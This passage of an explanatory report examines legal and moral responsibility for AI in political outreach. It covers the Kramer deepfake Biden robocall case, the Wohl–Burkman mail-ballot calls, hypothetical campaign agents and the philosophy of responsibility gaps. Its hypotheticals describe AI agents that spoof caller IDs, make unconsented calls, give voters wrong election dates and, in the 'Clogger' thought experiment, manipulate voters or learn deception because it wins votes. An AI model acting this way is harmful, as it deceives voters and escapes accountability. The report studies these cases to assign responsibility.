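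### Kramer's acquittal and the civil judgment

New Hampshire prosecutors charged Kramer with one felony and one misdemeanour for each of 13 voters who got the call. The felony law forbids "knowingly attempting to prevent or deter another person from voting" by deceptive means, according to the New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). The misdemeanour was falsely claiming to be a candidate during a phone call.

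In June 2025 a jury acquitted Kramer of all 22 charges that went to trial (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*). Kramer admitted organising the calls, so the jury did not have to decide who was behind them. He testified that he had wanted to warn people about AI, and called it "my one good deed this year". His lawyers argued that the suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary, which made it a mere straw poll. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never gave Biden's name and Biden was not a declared candidate in the primary.

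Jurors don't give reasons, so nobody can be sure which argument persuaded them. But the two legal arguments didn't depend on AI and would have applied equally if Kramer had hired a human impressionist.

Five months later, the federal court ordered Kramer to pay $7,500 to each of the three voters and banned him from making similar calls anywhere in the country. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) bases the sum on $500 per voter under the TCPA and $1,000 under each of two state laws. One law requires recorded political messages to name who is behind them, and the other bans callers from knowingly misrepresenting a call's origin. The court tripled each voter's $2,500 total because Kramer had acted knowingly.

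None of the three voters had believed the message, and all voted, but the judge had already held that receiving the unlawful call was enough injury to sue. The injury has to be the plaintiff's own, though. In 2014 New Hampshire's Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by a candidate who was the subject of a robocall but had not received it.

The civil case was easier to win partly because the voters only had to show that their claims were more likely true than not, whereas prosecutors had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The voters also didn't need to prove voter suppression to get damages, because the three laws that provided them concern how a caller makes and labels a call. Kramer also never appeared in court, and courts treat a defendant who doesn't appear as having conceded the facts in the complaint. With a good lawyer, he might have won on some points. For example, courts disagree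 about whether private parties can sue under the part of the Voting Rights Act that the League relied on, and the magistrate judge assumed that they could without deciding the question.

#### What Kramer has paid

In December 2025, Kramer told reporters he would pay neither the $22,500 nor the $6 million (Insurance Journal, 2025). No later reports suggest he has changed his mind.

Kramer can ignore the FCC's fine for now without breaking the law. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held that an FCC fine is not binding until the Justice Department sues to collect it and wins, before a jury if the defendant wants one. The Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) adds that unpaid fines earn no interest and that the government has five years from the date of the order to sue, which in Kramer's case means until September 2029. The $22,500 court judgment is already binding and earns interest,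 but the three voters have to collect it themselves.

Lingo's $1 million is the only payment anyone in the case is known to have agreed to. The company had a licensed business to protect and settled within seven months. The person who planned everything owes far more and has refused to pay any of it.

### The 2020 calls about mail ballots

Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, two right-wing activists, targeted about 85,000 voters in five states with recorded calls in the late summer of 2020, according to Michigan Public (2022). The recording falsely warned that police would use the personal details of people who voted by mail to track down old warrants, and that credit card companies would use them to collect debts. Michigan's attorney general said the calls in that state targeted mostly Black voters in Detroit.

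The FCC fined them under the TCPA for calling mobile phones without consent. When announcing the fine, FCC officials said investigators had gone through the dialling companies' records of every call and found 1,141 calls to mobile phones. The investigators then phoned people who had received the calls and found no evidence of consent. The fine was $4,500 per call (The Washington Times, 2021), or $5,134,500 in total. It covered little more than 1% of the reported calls, and the threats about police and debts did not affect whether those calls were illegal.

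Wohl and Burkman argued that the dialling companies they had hired were responsible. Telecompetitor, citing the men's own emails, reports that the FCC rejected this argument. The dialling companies supplied evidence in the case, and the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2023) penalises only the two men and Burkman's firm. If the Justice Department has to sue for the money, its five-year deadline expires in June 2028.

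Criminal law worked better against Burkman and Wohl than it did in New Hampshire. Both men pleaded guilty to telecommunications fraud in Ohio, where a judge ordered them to spend 500 hours registering people to vote. In Michigan, they fought the charges for years before pleading no contest to four felonies, including bribing or intimidating voters (Michigan Public, 2025). On 1 December 2025, more than five years after the calls, the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Burkman and Wohl Sentenced for Intimidating Voters in Robocall Case* (2025) announced their sentence of one year's probation.

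The civil case relied on section 11(b) of the Voting Rights Act of 1965, which prohibits intimidating, threatening or coercing voters, or attempting to do so. A federal court in New York held that a message counts as intimidation if a reasonable recipient who knew the context would take it as a threat of injury meant to deter people from voting. The injury can be legal or economic as well as physical, so warnings about warrants and debts qualified. The court made the two men send calls correcting the false claims, and a later settlement cost them more than $1 million.

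### Which laws required proof of intent

| Law | Used against | State of mind required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in Caller ID Act | Kramer | Knowledge that the number was misleading, and intent to defraud or cause harm | $6 million fine |
| FCC rules on vouching for numbers | Lingo | None | $1 million settlement |
| TCPA | Kramer; Wohl and Burkman | None for basic liability; knowing or wilful conduct for triple damages | Part of the $7,500 per voter; $5.1 million fine |
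| Voting Rights Act, section 11(b) | Kramer; the calling firms; Wohl and Burkman | Unsettled | Court orders; settlements |
| New Hampshire voter suppression law | Kramer | A knowing attempt to deter someone from voting | Acquittal |
| Michigan election crimes | Wohl and Burkman | Intent to deceive | Probation |

The Voting Rights Act is the hardest of these to classify because it is unclear whether a violation requires intent. The House committee that considered the bill in 1965 wrote that no one would have to prove subjective purpose or intent. The New York court's test also focuses on how a reasonable person would understand the message. But the judge described the New Hampshire call as an attempt to intimidate voters, and an attempt normally implies intent.

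### How investigators traced the calls

Kramer was wrong when he told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because the number was fake. A fake number hides the caller only from the person who answers. Each phone company still knows which company or customer passed it the call, so investigators can trace it back one company at a time.

Sullivan complained to the state attorney general the morning after the calls. A phone industry group that traces illegal calls found that many of the calls had entered the network through a carrier called Lingo, which named Life. On 7 February, 17 days after the calls, Life answered an FCC subpoena, and its answer led to Voice Broadcasting and then to that company's client, Kramer. The magician told his story to NBC News more than two weeks later.

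This method would work equally well on calls that an AI agent placed, because phone companies record where a call came from, not who decided to make it. It would not help with emails that an agent sent.

Intent would be harder to prove if an AI agent had chosen the time, the list and the number to display. The FCC had Kramer's emails giving all three, and an interview in which he said he had chosen Sullivan's number deliberately. With an agent, investigators would have its instructions and logs, assuming the operator had kept them. Even a detailed record of why the agent picked Sullivan's number would not be evidence that Kramer knew about the choice.

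### If an agent had made the choices

Kramer says he wanted to get people talking about the dangers of AI in elections. Suppose he had given an agent a budget and only that goal, then learned from the news that it had written the script, cloned Biden's voice, picked Sullivan's number and ordered the calls.

The $6 million fine would probably fail, because it required Kramer to know about the misleading number and to intend fraud or harm. Each voter could still recover $500 under the TCPA, which doesn't require knowledge. The state law on naming who is behind a recorded message doesn't require it either for a person who delivers the message, so each voter could also recover $1,000 under that law. Voters would lose the $1,000 under the other state law, which requires a knowing misrepresentation, and their damages would no longer be tripled. Each would get $1,500 instead of $7,500, or just $500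 if the court decided that only the calling firm had "delivered" the message.

The case would be harder if Kramer had given the agent a worse instruction, such as to keep Democrats at home. He would then have intended harm without knowing about the false number. The caller ID law requires both intent and knowledge, so a court would have to decide whether someone who orders a result can be said to know the deceptive methods that software uses to get it.

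Lingo's position would be the same, since it would have vouched for the same unchecked number. The calling firms might have a stronger defense, because the claim against them relied heavily on the inference that somebody at Voice Broadcasting knew what the message said. If software had taken the order and added the opt-out sentence automatically, perhaps nobody there would have known. It would be perverse for a vendor to escape liability because it had automated its own checks. A duty like the one in the settlement, to have a person listen to the message first, would prevent that.

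If an AI agent had run the calls, the fine against Wohl and Burkman would be the most likely penalty to be upheld. The FCC may fine anyone who breaks its rules "willfully or repeatedly", and 1,141 calls without consent are repeated violations regardless of who chose the numbers. The FCC might reduce the amount, because it takes culpability into account. Blaming an agent would also be a weaker defence than blaming the dialling companies, which were separate businesses that could have refused the job. The criminal cases would be much weaker unless the men had asked for false threats or had let the calls continue after hearing the recording.

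### The laws on deceiving voters and the wrong election date

The California agent that gave 400 voters the wrong date probably broke none of the laws on intimidating or deceiving voters. The calling firms in New Hampshire argued that the Biden message was at most misinformation, and that misinformation was not enough for a claim under the Voting Rights Act. The judge rejected their description of the message, finding that it was designed to make people afraid that they would lose their vote in November if they voted in the primary. A wrong date doesn't frighten voters, so the firms' argument would be much stronger in the California case.

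State laws against deceiving voters fit the subject better, but they require knowledge or intent. New Hampshire's law covers misleading information of any kind, but only when someone knowingly uses it to try to stop a person from voting. California's similar offence requires knowledge and intent to deceive. In 2024 Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in the Burkman case that the state's intimidation law could apply to pure speech about voting procedures only if the speech was intentionally false and meant to deter or influence a vote. An unintended error by a campaign's software doesn't meet any of these tests.

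Federal prosecutors have also used a law against conspiring to violate people's rights. They charged Douglass Mackey under it for posting images in 2016 that told Hillary Clinton's supporters they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023, but a federal appeals court threw out the conviction in July 2025 because the government had not proved that he agreed with anyone else to post the images. Someone working alone with an AI agent would have an even better defence, since a conspiracy requires at least two people and the agent would not count as one.

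If campaign staff see the wrong date in the logs and leave the agent running, they know that it is misleading voters. Prosecutors would still have to show that the staff wanted to keep people from voting and were not just slow or careless. That would be hard if the 400 voters included the campaign's own likely supporters.

The damages in the New Hampshire case don't fill this gap, because the court awarded them for how Kramer made the calls, not for the false advice in them. A misled voter would get more help from the corrective calls that the New York court ordered Wohl and Burkman to make in October 2020, while people could still vote. The California campaign could use its agent's log to issue corrections without waiting for a court order.

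## Philosophical arguments about responsibility gaps

Nobody may be legally liable for the 400 wrong election dates in the California example, but somebody could still deserve blame for them. Since 2004, philosophers have argued about whether machines can cause harm that nobody can fairly be blamed for. Most of them write about weapons, cars and medical software. Political outreach adds a complication, because people usually judge deception by what the speaker intended, and an AI agent may not have intentions.

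### Matthias on learning machines

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) begins with the ordinary practice of blaming whoever had control over what a machine did. The manufacturer explains how a device will behave, and anyone who uses it as instructed accepts responsibility for the result. The person who lights a candle is to blame if it burns down a house in normal use, but the manufacturer is to blame if it explodes.

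Matthias argued that learning machines break this pattern. His argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns while in use changes its own behaviour, so neither its maker nor its operator can fully predict or control it.
3. Neither of them is therefore responsible for what it does as a result of learning.
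4. The machine isn't responsible either, which Matthias mostly takes for granted.
5. So nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns a building's traffic patterns and leaves an executive waiting half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually fall, but it could not have predicted or prevented that wait. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so he wanted a new moral and legal approach to the gap.

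Step 2 needs some adjustment for campaign agents, because the language model inside an agent usually doesn't change while the agent is working. The agent's behaviour is hard to predict mainly because voters can write anything to it. An agent that rewrites its messages based on which ones work is closer to the machines Matthias had in mind.

The argument's demand for foresight is its weakest part, because statistical knowledge is often enough for blame. Matthias dismissed statistical predictions in a footnote, on the grounds that knowing 97% of lifts run well does not guarantee that a given lift will. But a campaign that knows its agent gets the election date wrong in 1 of every 100 conversations, and lets it hold 40,000 conversations, can expect to mislead about 400 voters. A restaurant owner who knows that the fridge is failing is likewise to blame when customers fall ill, even if the owner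 couldn't predict which ones would.

### Sparrow's process of elimination

In *Killer robots*, Sparrow (2007) reached a similar conclusion by ruling out the parties who might be responsible. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers trying to surrender, and asked whom a court should try for the war crime.

If the programmers were not negligent and had warned the military that the aircraft might attack the wrong targets, Sparrow thought it unfair to blame them, just as it would be unfair to blame parents for what their adult children do. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out, as officers do when they fire long-range artillery. But the more freely the aircraft picks its own targets, the less control the officer has over whom it kills. Blaming the aircraft makes sense only if people could punish it, and Sparrow doubted that a machine could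 suffer in a way that would count as punishment. He concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death.

By the same reasoning, no one is to blame in the California example if the developer, the sponsor and the agent all have valid excuses. The developer warned its customers that the model makes mistakes, and did not know that a campaign was using it. The sponsor asked for more support among undecided voters, but did not ask for wrong dates or for calls to 3,000 people who had never consented. The agent can't suffer, so switching it off would not punish it.

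The sponsor has the weakest excuse. Sparrow conceded that if a weapon's autonomy only makes it unpredictable, the officer may be responsible for it, as with artillery. But he expected future weapons to act on ends of their own, and compared them to child soldiers, who make decisions their commanders do not control but are too young to be blamed. The campaign agents of 2026 look more like artillery, since the sponsor supplies the goal. Even if the child soldier comparison fit, most people would blame a commander for the civilians the children killed, as well as for recruiting them.

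An argument by elimination also works only if its list of who might be responsible is complete. Sparrow's list has no equivalent of the vendor, which was in the best position to prevent both the unwanted calls and the wrong dates.

Sparrow accepted that human approval of each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but expected armies to drop it because it would slow them down in battle. Campaign vendors that promise almost instant replies face similar but weaker pressure to drop human approval.

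### Five things that can be missing

People use the term "responsibility gap" to mean different things. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguished four problems, each with its own causes. *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (Danaher, 2016) had already described a fifth.

| Gap | What is missing | In the California example |
|---|---|---|
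| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Opens only if everyone took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain what happened and why | Opens if nobody can explain why the agent changed the date |
| Public accountability | A public body that can explain its decisions and face consequences | Mostly doesn't arise, since a campaign is not a public body |
| Active responsibility | People who know that preventing harm is their job, and who are able and willing to do it | Opens if the vendor and the campaign each leave the checking to the other |
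| Retribution | Someone who deserves the punishment that people want to see | Probably small for a wrong date, larger for an invented scandal |

The gap in active responsibility is the easiest to overlook because it arises before anything goes wrong. It is also the easiest to close, since the vendor and the campaign can agree before launch who will test the agent and who will read its logs. The public accountability gap would matter much more if a county election office used the same agent to answer voters' questions. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that when governments buy such systems, decisions move from officials to programmers and contractors whose work the public rarely sees.

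Danaher argued that people who suffer harm look for a culprit who deserves punishment, and that robots will cause more and more harm for which no one deserves it. He thought gaps in compensation were easier to deal with, because insurance or strict liability can cover them. Money does not satisfy the desire to see a guilty person punished. He also held that a person deserves that kind of punishment only for intention, recklessness or gross negligence. If a campaign forgot to test its agent in Spanish and a voter lost her vote as a result, the campaign was careless but may not have been grossly negligent, so the voter might want a harsher penalty than anyone deserves.

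If nobody deserves punishment, no guilty person is escaping it, and a strict believer in just deserts has no grounds to object. Danaher accepted this, but he worried that people whose desire to punish goes unmet may pick a scapegoat or lose faith in the courts.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be (2025)* calls the current concept defective and proposes replacing it with two others, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". In the California example, the first term could describe the position of a voter who can't find out who ran the agent, and the second that of a campaign that answers for dates only the vendor can fix. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, connect the dispute over responsibility gaps to much older disagreements about responsibility itself, including whether people deserve blame for harm they did not foresee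 but should have. Much of the case against the existence of such gaps depends on the answer to that question.

### Doubts about whether there is a gap

Friedman's *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)* sorts responses to the responsibility gap into those that deny it exists, those that accept it but see little reason to worry, and those that treat it as a real problem. Daniel Tigard takes the first position in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), arguing that moral responsibility is flexible enough to cope with new kinds of machine. People hold one another responsible in several ways, such as asking for reasons, judging someone's character or demanding that they make amends. If one of these is inappropriate in a given case, others may still be appropriate. For example, a misled voter can ask the campaign for an explanation and a correction even if nobody there deserves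 punishment.

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks those who argue for such gaps to say when they occur, though he doesn't deny that they could exist. He defines a gap as a case in which a system's autonomy leaves nobody responsible for what it did. He imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, even though she could not have predicted exactly what the vehicle would do.

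This leaves defenders of the gap with a dilemma. The claim that a machine's autonomy excuses even careless people is very implausible. If they say instead that it excuses only careful people, they have to explain which careful people would have deserved blame had they used an ordinary machine. Königs thinks nobody has done so.

#### Deployment as the fault

A more direct reply to Matthias is that knowingly deploying an unpredictable system can itself be the fault. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she could have chosen not to drink before driving. Similarly, a campaign that can't control each message still decides whether to launch the agent, what tools to give it and whether to check its answers. California's AB 316 applies a similar idea by barring defendants from blaming the AI's autonomy.

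This reply could also imply that sending out volunteers is wrong, since they are unpredictable too. It isn't wrong, so the fault must be taking more risk than the purpose justifies. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argued in 2016 that a robot's failures need not be anyone's fault if its makers have reduced the risk as far as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. When a well-built bridge collapses, people accept that there may be no one to blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this restates the problem, because nobody has settled what reasonable care means for AI.

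Their objection is stronger for some messages than for others. Election dates come from an official calendar, so it is clear what a careful vendor would do. No such source exists for political argument. An agent that discusses a candidate's record with thousands of people will sometimes exaggerate, and reasonable people will disagree about how much exaggeration a careful campaign should tolerate.

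#### Blame that is too small

Even if every harm can be traced to someone's carelessness, the blame may not match the wrong. Suppose a campaign's AI agent invents a story that the opposing candidate took bribes. Someone at the campaign was careless in letting the agent discuss the opponent unsupervised, but nobody there lied. A human who made up the story would deserve blame for a malicious lie.

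Königs's definition excludes this case because he assumes that a gap means no responsibility at all, rather than reduced responsibility. The problem is still serious, and it is probably the most common form the gap will take in politics. The public sees what looks like a deliberate smear, but the campaign can truthfully say that its only fault was poor supervision.

#### Whether gaps matter

Königs also argues that responsibility gaps would do little harm. If only careful people escape blame, everyone still has a reason to be careful, contrary to critics' fear that people who can't be blamed will stop taking care. This is a good answer as long as someone can identify the careless person. In part (c) of the California example, the private individual who ran the agent may deserve blame but escape it because nobody knows who they are.

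In the later paper *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Danaher argues that some gaps are welcome because machines can relieve people of choices in which every option is wrong. This might comfort a doctor deciding which patient gets the last ventilator, but the argument is of little use to a campaign, because no competing duty requires telling a voter the wrong election date.

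### Responsibility through command and supervision

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich disputed the claim that commanders lack control. He argued that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command, even when they don't decide how their orders are carried out. Sven Nyholm reached a compatible view in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018). He described a self-driving car and the people around it as collaborators, with the humans in charge because they set the goal, watch how the machine performs and can stop or change it. He therefore placed responsibility with the people who direct and supervise the machine.

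Both views fit the 3,000 calls well, because the campaign gave the agent its goal, could see the contact list growing and could have stopped the calls. They fit the wrong dates less well if the agent was holding thousands of conversations at once in several languages. A supervisor who read none of them would be at fault for that alone, but one who read 100 would probably miss a rare error, despite having a reasonable chance of noticing a common one.

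Himmelreich also proposed a test under which a gap exists when nobody is responsible for what a machine with only minimal agency did, but a human who did the same thing would be responsible. Königs replies that the result depends on which human one imagines. A volunteer who gave out the wrong date because the campaign's notes were wrong would be blameless, but one who guessed would be to blame. Applying the test to the California example therefore requires deciding which volunteer the agent resembles.

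In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by spreading responsibility along the military chain of command. A campaign has a similar chain, from candidate to manager to staff. But the vendor and the developer are separate businesses, and a campaign manager can't order a developer to change its model.

Blaming commanders for what their subordinates do can also be unfair. Danaher gives the example of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the United States executed in 1946 for crimes his troops had committed in the Philippines. His communications had broken down, and he allegedly did not know what his troops were doing. A candidate who hired a reputable vendor and asked sensible questions would be less blameworthy than one who told staff not to bring her bad news, even if their AI agents made the same mistake.

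### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson coined the term "the problem of many hands" for the difficulty of assigning blame when many officials contribute to a decision. Königs sets the problem aside because it can arise without AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI makes it worse by adding contributors and making their contributions harder to trace.

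A wrong date could easily arise this way. Suppose the campaign's notes give both the registration deadline and the election date. The vendor's software shortens the notes to save space and drops a heading, so the model gives voters the registration deadline when they ask when to vote. Each step was harmless on its own, and each party can truthfully say the mistake would not have happened without the others.

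People can also blame the wrong person in such cases. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human can similarly absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots with confusing information. Public discussion focused more on the pilots' errors than on how automation had shaped the situation they faced.

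In a campaign, the obvious person to blame is a junior staff member who clicks "approve" on batches of AI-written texts. If 400 voters get the wrong date, the campaign can dismiss that person and say that a human signed off on every message. Approving messages in bulk gives the staff member no real control over them, so the blame is misplaced, even though it seems to close the responsibility gap by supplying a name, a decision and a punishment. A fairer test is whether the person had the time to read the messages, the authority to change the AI's instructions and the power to stop the texts from going out.

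Searching for someone to blame can itself do harm. Danaher's worry about scapegoats applies most strongly to organisations that shut down soon after an event, as campaigns do after an election. By the time anyone asks who chose the vendor, the senior people may have left.

### Answering for harm without being at fault

In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener argues that AI produces too many responsible people, not too few. He understands responsibility as answerability, a duty to explain oneself to those one has harmed. On his account, a person who caused or helped cause a harm is answerable for it if she already had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

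Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. He supports this with the legal philosopher John Gardner's idea that when someone fails to do what they had reason to do, that reason remains as a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who can't take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise.

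Kiener extends this to harms with many causes. He imagines an autonomous vehicle whose software speeds up whenever the fog seems to clear, and an owner who has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly on wet roads. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused a crash alone, but together they do. Kiener holds that the software's designer and the owner must both answer for the crash, and that each person's answerability doesn't shrink as more people share it.

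On this view, the vendor and the campaign both owe the 400 voters an explanation, even if both were careful. The developer may owe one too, if it had a duty to guard against false election information. This would at least partly close the moral accountability gap, because an explanation can be useful without a technical account of the model. For example, it would be of some use to voters to hear, "We tested it, it still failed, and here is the correct date."

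Defenders of the responsibility gap can accept all of this and still say that nobody deserves blame, because Kiener has changed what "responsible" means. He also doesn't prove that strict answerability exists, and claims only that it best explains cases like the lorry driver's. Having several answerable parties can also leave a voter worse off if each one refers her to the next.

#### Volunteering to answer

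One proposed solution is for someone to accept responsibility voluntarily. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* (2022), Kiener argues that people can make themselves answerable for a harm, even after it occurs, by declaring that they are, much as consent creates a permission. He denies that they can make themselves blameworthy this way.

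Kiener's restriction is sensible. A candidate who announces that she will take the blame for her agent's errors does not become guilty of them by saying so, and it would be unjust to punish her as if she were. But she can commit herself to explaining the errors, correcting them and apologising for them. Nyholm, Lang and a co-author, writing about medical AI, also want the people involved to take on some responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault.

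A 2002 law requires American federal candidates to take public responsibility for their television and radio advertisements by stating that they approve the message. A candidate can't honestly say that about thousands of AI conversations she has never read, but she could promise to answer for whatever her assistant tells voters and publish an address for complaints. Voters would have reason to believe her if she corrected errors quickly, including errors that had helped her. This proposal doesn't address anonymous operators, who have strong reasons not to accept responsibility voluntarily.

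### Deception without a deceiver

A lie is usually defined as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. The California agent's wrong dates were not lies if the software has no beliefs, or if it had mixed up two dates. But a voter who turns up a day late loses her vote even if nobody intended that, and she has a complaint against whoever invited her to rely on a message they hadn't checked.

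The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described another kind of bad speech, "bullshit", in which the speaker doesn't care whether what they say is true. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the idea to language models in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024). It is useful here because it shifts attention from the intention behind each sentence to the standards of whoever produced the speech. A campaign that lets a model write election dates and doesn't check them is indifferent to the truth, even if it would prefer the dates to be right.

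#### Clogger

In a 2023 essay that Asia Times republished, Archon Fung and Lawrence Lessig imagined an extreme case, a machine called "Clogger" whose only goal is to maximise its candidate's chance of winning. It writes a different message for each voter, learns by trial and error which messages change people's votes, and adapts during the conversation. It has "no regard for truth", because accuracy isn't part of its goal.

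Its methods don't have to be political. Fung and Lessig suggest that it might bury an opponent's message under sports and entertainment news, or send someone advertisements for incontinence products just as the opponent's messages arrive. Nobody at the campaign would have thought of these tricks, and perhaps they would never be discovered.

If manipulation requires someone who intends to manipulate, Clogger doesn't manipulate anyone. This conclusion is hard to accept, and there are at least three ways to avoid it.

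One response to the responsibility gap is to locate the intention in the campaign's instructions to its software. A campaign that tells its software to win votes by whatever works has chosen to accept whatever methods the software uses. Similarly, someone who hires thugs to "make sure he pays" can't plead ignorance of how they did it. This argument is stronger when the campaign knew that the likely methods included deception, and weaker when it sincerely expected the software to use good arguments.

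Another option is to drop the requirement of intention. The philosopher Michael Klenk argues that manipulation is a form of carelessness, in which the manipulator wants to influence people but doesn't care whether the influence helps them see good reasons. Clogger's owner fits this description. But the description may be too broad, because it also fits much ordinary advertising, including most campaign slogans.

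Finally, a message can be deceptive because of its function. Some orchids resemble female bees, and male bees pollinate them while trying to mate. Biologists call this deception without supposing that the flower intends anything, since the resemblance persists only because it fools the bees. By the same reasoning, if an agent kept sending false dates because doing so kept an opponent's supporters at home, those messages would be deceptive even if no person had noticed the pattern.

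This last approach distinguishes a reply-only agent that gives a wrong date by accident from an agent that learns to give wrong dates because they help it win, even though the two cases look identical to the voter. Nobody chose the second agent's strategy, but the people who set a goal of winning without requiring truthfulness are more to blame for that strategy than for the accident, because they created the conditions that rewarded it.

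Clogger was a thought experiment, and a real version would face practical limits. Ballots are secret, so it could not directly measure which messages had changed votes. It would have to rely on substitutes, such as what voters told it, and might become good mainly at getting people to say they agree. Lazar and Cuéllar also point out that changing votes is very difficult, and that rivals soon copy any tool that gives one side an advantage. Fung and Lessig expect the copying too, but think it makes matters worse because elections would go to whoever had the better machine. Their conclusion depends on the machines being powerful enough to decide elections, but the moral objection to manipulation applies regardless, since trying to manipulate someone is wrong even if it fails.

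### Whether voters are owed someone who can answer

Sparrow thought that killing enemies without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. This was his deepest reason for wanting a responsible person, and it had little to do with punishment. Voters might have a similar but weaker claim. A candidate is asking for power over them, and she shows them little respect if nobody can answer for what they are told in her name.

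Königs rejects Sparrow's argument. He says that showing respect matters much less than saving lives, and that there are other ways to show it, such as a monument or a minute of silence. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, he would accept the responsibility gap. His reply is weaker when applied to campaign agents. Their benefits are real, since they make outreach cheaper and let a campaign talk to more people in more languages, but they don't save lives. A campaign can also easily show respect in a better way, by having someone read complaints and correct mistakes.

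Promises give voters a stronger claim. Suppose the agent tells a renter that the candidate will vote for a limit on rent increases, and she votes accordingly. If nobody at the campaign knows about the promise, nobody intends to keep it. The campaign must either honour a commitment it never chose or disown what its agent told her in the candidate's name. Lazar and Cuéllar hold that democracy is valuable partly because citizens decide together what to aim for, and citizens can't do that with a candidate who doesn't know what she has offered them.

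Voters' claim to an answer doesn't mean that every political message needs a named author. People have long read anonymous leaflets, and they can discount them because nobody is vouching for the contents. A text in a candidate's name gives people a reason to trust it. Voters' claim to an answer is therefore strongest when an agent speaks for someone, and when it makes a promise or tells people how to vote. An anonymous agent that pretends to speak for a campaign wrongs voters by misleading them and by sending them to the wrong people for an answer.

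### A named human for every agent

Adam Schiavi, an anaesthesiologist and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, has turned these concerns into a practical proposal. In Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem* (2026), he responds to the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh with a scheme he calls "authorized agency". It has four parts:

- An authority envelope sets out what the agent may do, to whom, with what data, and when it must stop or ask.
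- A human-of-record, named publicly, authorises the envelope and answers for the agent even if it goes beyond it.
- Interrupt authority lets that person pause or disable the agent without suffering a penalty at work.
- An answerability chain connects each action to the person who authorised it.

For the California agent, the envelope might allow texts to a fixed list of numbers, on named topics, with election dates copied from the official calendar. The agent would have to stop if it received a question outside those topics. Writing this down would help close the gap in active responsibility, because the vendor and the campaign would have to settle who checks what before the agent contacts anyone. Publicly naming who is responsible would help voters who don't know where to complain.

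The main danger is that a campaign could name an intern as the human-of-record, making them a crumple zone who takes the blame without having had real control. Schiavi tries to prevent this by requiring someone "whose authority is real", and Champagne and Tonkens's condition of high standing would help make that requirement precise. The right person is probably the campaign manager or the candidate. Protecting that person from penalties for stopping an agent matters as much as their seniority, because stopping one two days before an election could lose the campaign votes.

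Naming one responsible person also works badly when several parties shape what the agent does. The campaign manager can answer for the goal and the contact list, but not for a weakness the developer did not disclose. She can fairly be expected to answer in Kiener's sense, by explaining and correcting what happened, even when the agent acts outside its set limits. But if the proposal makes her take all the blame, it repeats the injustice of the Yamashita case. A better version would name one person for voters to contact and keep a record of what the vendor and developer each controlled.

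Speed is another problem because an agent can send thousands of messages while its human-of-record is asleep. A right to interrupt therefore does little without automatic limits that pause the agent when something looks wrong. Schiavi also describes what responsible people should do but not how to make others comply, so the private individual in part (c) could refuse to name anyone.

#### Legal personhood for AI

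Some legal scholars have considered making AI systems legal persons, so that the systems themselves could owe money or break the law. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested studying such a status for the most sophisticated robots. Schiavi argues that legal personhood would lead to "responsibility laundering", in which people escape responsibility by blaming the agent. He sees personhood as a tool for assigning rights and duties, not a discovery about a machine's inner nature. A system that can't repair the damage or bear a penalty is a poor holder of duties, even if it can imitate regret.

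Making AI agents legal persons would add little to compensation and would make it easier for everyone else involved to blame the agent. The best argument for personhood is the analogy with companies, which have no feelings either, but which the law treats as persons and makes pay for harm. An AI agent with its own insurance could compensate the 3,000 people it called illegally, even if its operator had no money. But somebody would have to pay for that insurance, and the law could require the operator or vendor to buy it without making the agent a person.

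Sparrow thought that a machine able to suffer as people do would have moral claims on us and could also bear responsibility. Its responsibility would not excuse the people who directed it, just as a volunteer's responsibility does not excuse the campaign manager who told her to mislead voters.

Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood. These laws prevent operators from formally shifting legal responsibility onto an AI, but an operator can still blame the software informally without any change in its legal status, as Shambaugh's anonymous correspondent did.

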